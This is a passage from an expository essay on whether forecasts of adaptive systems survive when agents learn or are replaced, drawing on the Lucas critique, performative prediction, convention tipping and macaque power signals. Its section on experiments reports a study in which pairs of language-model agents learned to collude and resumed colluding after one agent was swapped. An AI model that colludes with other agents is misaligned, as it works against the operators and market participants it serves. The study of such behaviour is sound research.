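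Replacement is harder to handle this way. An observer can use a program's log to infer what the program has learned, but usually not to predict when a developer will install a new version. The observer could treat the version number as an input to the system, as in an epsilon-transducer, but there are no data on how the system responds to a new version until that version has run.

### Patterns that fail when people act on them

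The best-known argument that adaptation undermines forecasts comes from the economist Robert Lucas, whose *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the use of large statistical models to compare government policies. Economists used past data to estimate the relations in these models, such as that between inflation and unemployment, and then simulated the effects of a new policy as if those relations were fixed. Lucas argued that the relations result from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy gives people reason to expect something different, so the relations change too.

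One of his examples is consumption. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fixed share, k, of the income they expect to last, and mostly ignore temporary gains and losses. An economist who sees only total income and compares it with spending will estimate that each extra dollar raises spending by

k × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

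If k is 0.9 and half of the variance in income is temporary, the economist estimates that households will spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. But if the government permanently raises everyone's income by a dollar, households will spend 90 cents of it. The forecast is half the actual amount, although the households still follow the same rule, because the economist's estimate depended on both the rule and the circumstances in which people applied it.

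Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. He thought this was partly because forecasters kept correcting them, for instance by adjusting an equation's constant after several errors in the same direction. Such corrections work well when behaviour drifts slowly, but they come too late for someone who wants to choose between policies in advance. An operator planning to change the fees in a market of AI agents has the same problem, at least if the agents anticipate what others will do.

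Publishing a pattern can also weaken it, because traders can act on what they read. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables that earlier research had found to predict stock returns. Compared with their returns in the original data, portfolios based on these variables earned on average 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. The first drop sets an upper limit on how much of the original success was luck, because the papers had not yet been published. The further drop suggests that investors learned from the papers, though the patterns did not generally disappear.

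Learning can also make behaviour hard to predict when nobody is exploiting a forecast. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield analysed two agents that repeatedly play rock-scissors-paper. Each agent keeps a score for each of the three moves, gives less weight to older results and favours the moves with higher scores. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while the value of a tie can differ between the agents. In one case, a tie is worth 0.5 to the first agent and 0.025 to the second, and their probabilities of playing each move follow a repeating cycle. When a tie is worth −0.365 to the second agent instead, the probabilities become chaotic. Chaos appeared across a significant part of the range of tie values they examined.

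These learning rules are fixed and involve no randomness, but chaos amplifies small errors in the measured scores. Including the learning state in the description therefore helps only for a limited time.

A coarser macro-variable may still be predictable. Sato and Crutchfield note that if the agents never forget, and play doesn't drift to the extremes, each agent's probabilities average out in the long run to the game's equilibrium, one-third for each move. An observer who can't predict the next round could still predict the totals for a very long series. Sato and Crutchfield expect unpredictability to dominate in large, varied populations, but they are extrapolating from two agents, and the outcome depends heavily on the game.

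### Patterns that learning preserves

*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) applies the same learning equations to games in which players want to match one another. If the players never forget, states in which they keep mixing their choices are unstable, and learning tends to lead each player to stick to one choice. Being predictable helps players match one another, whereas in rock-scissors-paper it makes them lose.

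A convention can therefore enforce itself. Suppose 24 agents all use the letter Q, and every week the operator replaces one of the original agents with a new one that can learn. Each newcomer meets 23 agents that use Q, and scores points only by using it too. After 24 weeks all the original agents are gone, but the group probably still uses Q. The convention might not survive if the operator replaced 20 agents at once, or if the newcomers did not adapt. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. Those features might help an operator decide how quickly to replace agents, though the paper also cites warnings that language-model agents still behave inconsistently in social simulations.

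Dennett gives a more general reason why some patterns last. He says systems arrive at them because they are good design, and they are "preserved under selection pressure". A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though they aren't written down anywhere in the bird. His chess computer in the Game of Life shows how such a regularity could survive replacement. If someone installed a stronger chess program, an observer who had learned which glider streams tend to follow which would have to start again. But an observer who expects the computer to make good moves would be right more often than before, provided the new program represents its moves in the same way.

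The same reasoning suggests which facts about AI agents will still hold after an upgrade. If developers reject every coding agent whose work fails a set of tests, the next version's code should usually pass those tests too. But this selection doesn't preserve the length of the agent's messages or the order in which it edits files, unless those affect the test results. If the developers start to care more about speed than about passing, later versions may also pass the tests less often.

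Parts can also keep a macro-variable stable by adjusting to it. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes this in a group of macaques. Once a monkey learns that it is likely to lose fights against another, it signals subordination to that monkey when they meet peacefully. The signal sums up a history of fights, so the monkeys no longer need to remember each one. A monkey's power is the degree to which the group agrees, as shown by these signals, that it can win fights. There are many fights an hour, but power changes much more slowly, so monkeys can use it to predict how much they stand to lose in an encounter. The most powerful monkeys can break up others' fights without being challenged.

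Flack calls power a *slow variable*, and thinks parts can adjust to a variable only if it changes slowly compared with the behaviour that produces it and with the time they need to estimate it. The strong form of the effect also requires that the variable predict the group's future and withstand small disturbances, and that nearly all members use it and largely agree about its value. These conditions make it plausible that a group could replace a member without losing its power structure, because a newcomer has good reason to learn who is powerful.

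A variable can stay stable after it stops reflecting the facts a group's members rely on it for, such as who can win a fight. Flack expects such a group to run into trouble eventually, and the slower the variable changes, the longer that may take. She also warns that a group whose members all respond the same way is likely to be sensitive to disturbances, which is a reason for caution about groups of identical AI agents.

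### When repeated retraining settles down

A forecaster whose forecasts influence the system has to adapt as well. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when a forecaster who keeps retraining a model on the results will eventually no longer need to change it.

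Suppose trading programs read an analyst's forecast, F, and the next average price is 53.5 + 0.5F dollars. If the analyst's model forecasts $111, the average is $109. After retraining, the model forecasts $109 and the average is $108. With further retraining, both approach $107. A forecast of $107 comes true, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. But if the programs trade against the forecast, and the average is 214 − F, a forecast of $111 leads to an average of $103, and a forecast of $103 leads to an average of $111. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between the two forever.

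In this example, retraining settles if changing the forecast by a dollar moves the average by less than a dollar. The general condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The *loss* is the penalty for errors. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, all starting models end up at the same stable one. The analyst minimises squared errors, so γ and β are equal and the condition is that ε is less than 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if the data respond too strongly to the model, or if the loss lacks either the required curvature or the limit on how quickly its slope changes.

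The condition rules out sudden jumps, which are common when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In an extreme version, every student with a forecast below one-half gets help and graduates, and every other student fails. A forecast of 1 then leads to failure, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. That leads to graduation, so retraining changes it back to 1, and the cycle repeats without end.

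Farina and Perdomo show that a forecaster can escape this cycle by using a better learning method. If the forecaster retrains on all past outcomes instead of just the latest, the forecasts are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one-half. A method has *no regret* if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that the models produced by any such method are stable as a group, however the population responds, if the forecaster picks among them at random. When the response is strong, finding a single stable model can be impossible or take an impractical amount of computing.

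A stable forecast may not be useful. A forecast of about one-half gives a student almost no information, but an outsider who sees the forecast and knows the cutoff can predict every outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, once we account for each model's influence on the data.

The original theorem also assumes that using the same model twice has the same effect both times. It therefore covers a population that responds to forecasts, but not one that learns to respond differently. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations whose response depends on every model used so far, which covers some kinds of learning.

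*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a case in which writers adjust their style to a shared language model while the model is updated on their writing. In the paper's mathematical model, the writers and the language model converge to a joint equilibrium. Writers who use a fixed language model, or one personalised to them, converge to different end points. How varied people's writing becomes therefore depends on how the language model is updated, and an effect measured with a fixed model does not automatically apply to one that keeps learning.

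### Experiments that changed the agents

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a pattern among AI agents survives replacement. It replaces one agent in a pair that has learned to collude with a fresh agent, then tracks the pair for five episodes while colluding still benefits them. Collusion returned in 24 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna agents, compared with 6 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini agents, the figures were 14 of 15 and 7 of 15. So the remaining agent's history makes a difference, but some of the collusion would have formed anyway.

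The newcomer's model also matters. GPT-6-Luna newcomers lowered the amount of collusion with both DeepSeek and Gemini partners, relative to newcomers of the partner's own model. Results also varied with the remaining agent's model. When a Gemini agent joined a DeepSeek colluder, collusion returned in 15 of 15 runs, but when it joined a GPT-6-Luna colluder, collusion returned in 9 of 15. According to *Sticky Collusion*, the speed at which collusion returns depends largely on how readily each model accepts when it has no history. To forecast a pair's behaviour after a swap, an observer therefore needs to know what the remaining agent remembers and how the new one behaves without any history. In a larger group, replacing one agent would presumably disrupt the pattern less, since more of the history would remain.

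Replacing every agent with a different model can stop a pattern from forming for reasons that have little to do with the group. When Riedl reran the number-guessing game with Qwen3, the agents sometimes got stuck. An agent might be told that the total was too low and later, after making the same guess, that it was too high. It treated this feedback as contradictory because it didn't account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Adding one line to the prompt made the groups more reliable, but comparing them with the original groups then involves both a new model and a new prompt.

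The way agents communicate can also make them difficult to replace. Agents that exchange text can usually read a newcomer's messages, but some systems save time by passing a model's internal numbers directly to the next agent, and a different model may not be able to use them. *LatBridge* (2026) studies how to keep such systems working after the operator replaces one agent's model.

El and colleagues tested whether their magnet-like equation works for a mixed group of 64 agents. They used each of their 32 personas twice, once with GPT-5.6-sol and once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the two halves differed only in the model. They report that the equation captures the mixed group's behaviour on new questions. But they had fitted its weights to the same mixed group on other questions, so the result shows that the form of the equation carries over to a mixed group, not that weights measured before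 the change would still work.

Training on varied languages may make collective behaviour more robust. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studied rings of simple cells that share a learned rule and must reach agreement by communicating with their neighbours. Cells trained with a single "language" became less accurate as their neighbours' languages grew more different. Cells trained on random mixtures were more accurate overall, and language differences hardly affected their accuracy. Mixed rings still took longer to agree than uniform ones, and the gap widened as ring size increased from 20 to 120 cells, so a test on a small group may underestimate how much mixing slows agreement.

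### Fit, freeze, change and score again

An observer can test whether a description survives by fitting it to one group of agents, freezing it, changing some of the agents and scoring its forecasts of the new group. The score can be the average of −log₂ q over all events, where q is the forecast probability of what happened. This is the average surprise per event in bits, so lower scores are better.

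The table applies this to the trading programs with unequal pause rates, when the share of a1 programs rises from 50% to 90%.

| Forecast | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One pause rate, frozen at 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.562 |
| One pause rate, refitted after the change | 0.722 | 0.529 |
| Separate rates for a1 and a2, frozen | 0.675 | 0.510 |

The frozen forecast scores better after the change, even though it now predicts far too many pauses, because pauses have become rarer and the group is easier to predict. Comparing the scores before and after would therefore give the wrong answer. The right comparison is with a forecast refitted to the new group, and the frozen forecast does worse than that by 0.033 bits per event. The forecast with separate rates loses nothing, because only the mix has changed.

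A refitted forecast also helps to show what kind of failure has occurred. If the refitted forecast does nearly as well as one based on the full log, the macro-variable still has approximate closure and only the numbers need updating. If the full log now gives much better forecasts, the observer needs a different coarse-graining. For agents that learn, repeating the comparison over time is useful because a steadily growing gap shows how quickly the frozen description is going out of date.

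The observer should fix the macro-variable and the scoring rule in advance, because with enough candidates one will probably survive by luck. Changing one thing at a time also helps. Replacing some agents with fresh copies of the same model shows how much the pattern depends on their memories, and replacing them with a new model that inherits those memories shows how much it depends on the model. The observer can also show the agents the forecast in some runs and hide it in others to find out whether they respond to it.

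El and colleagues' equation would be a good candidate for testing this. They could fit its weights to groups of only GPT-5.6-sol or only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then use those weights, unchanged, to forecast the mixed group of 64.
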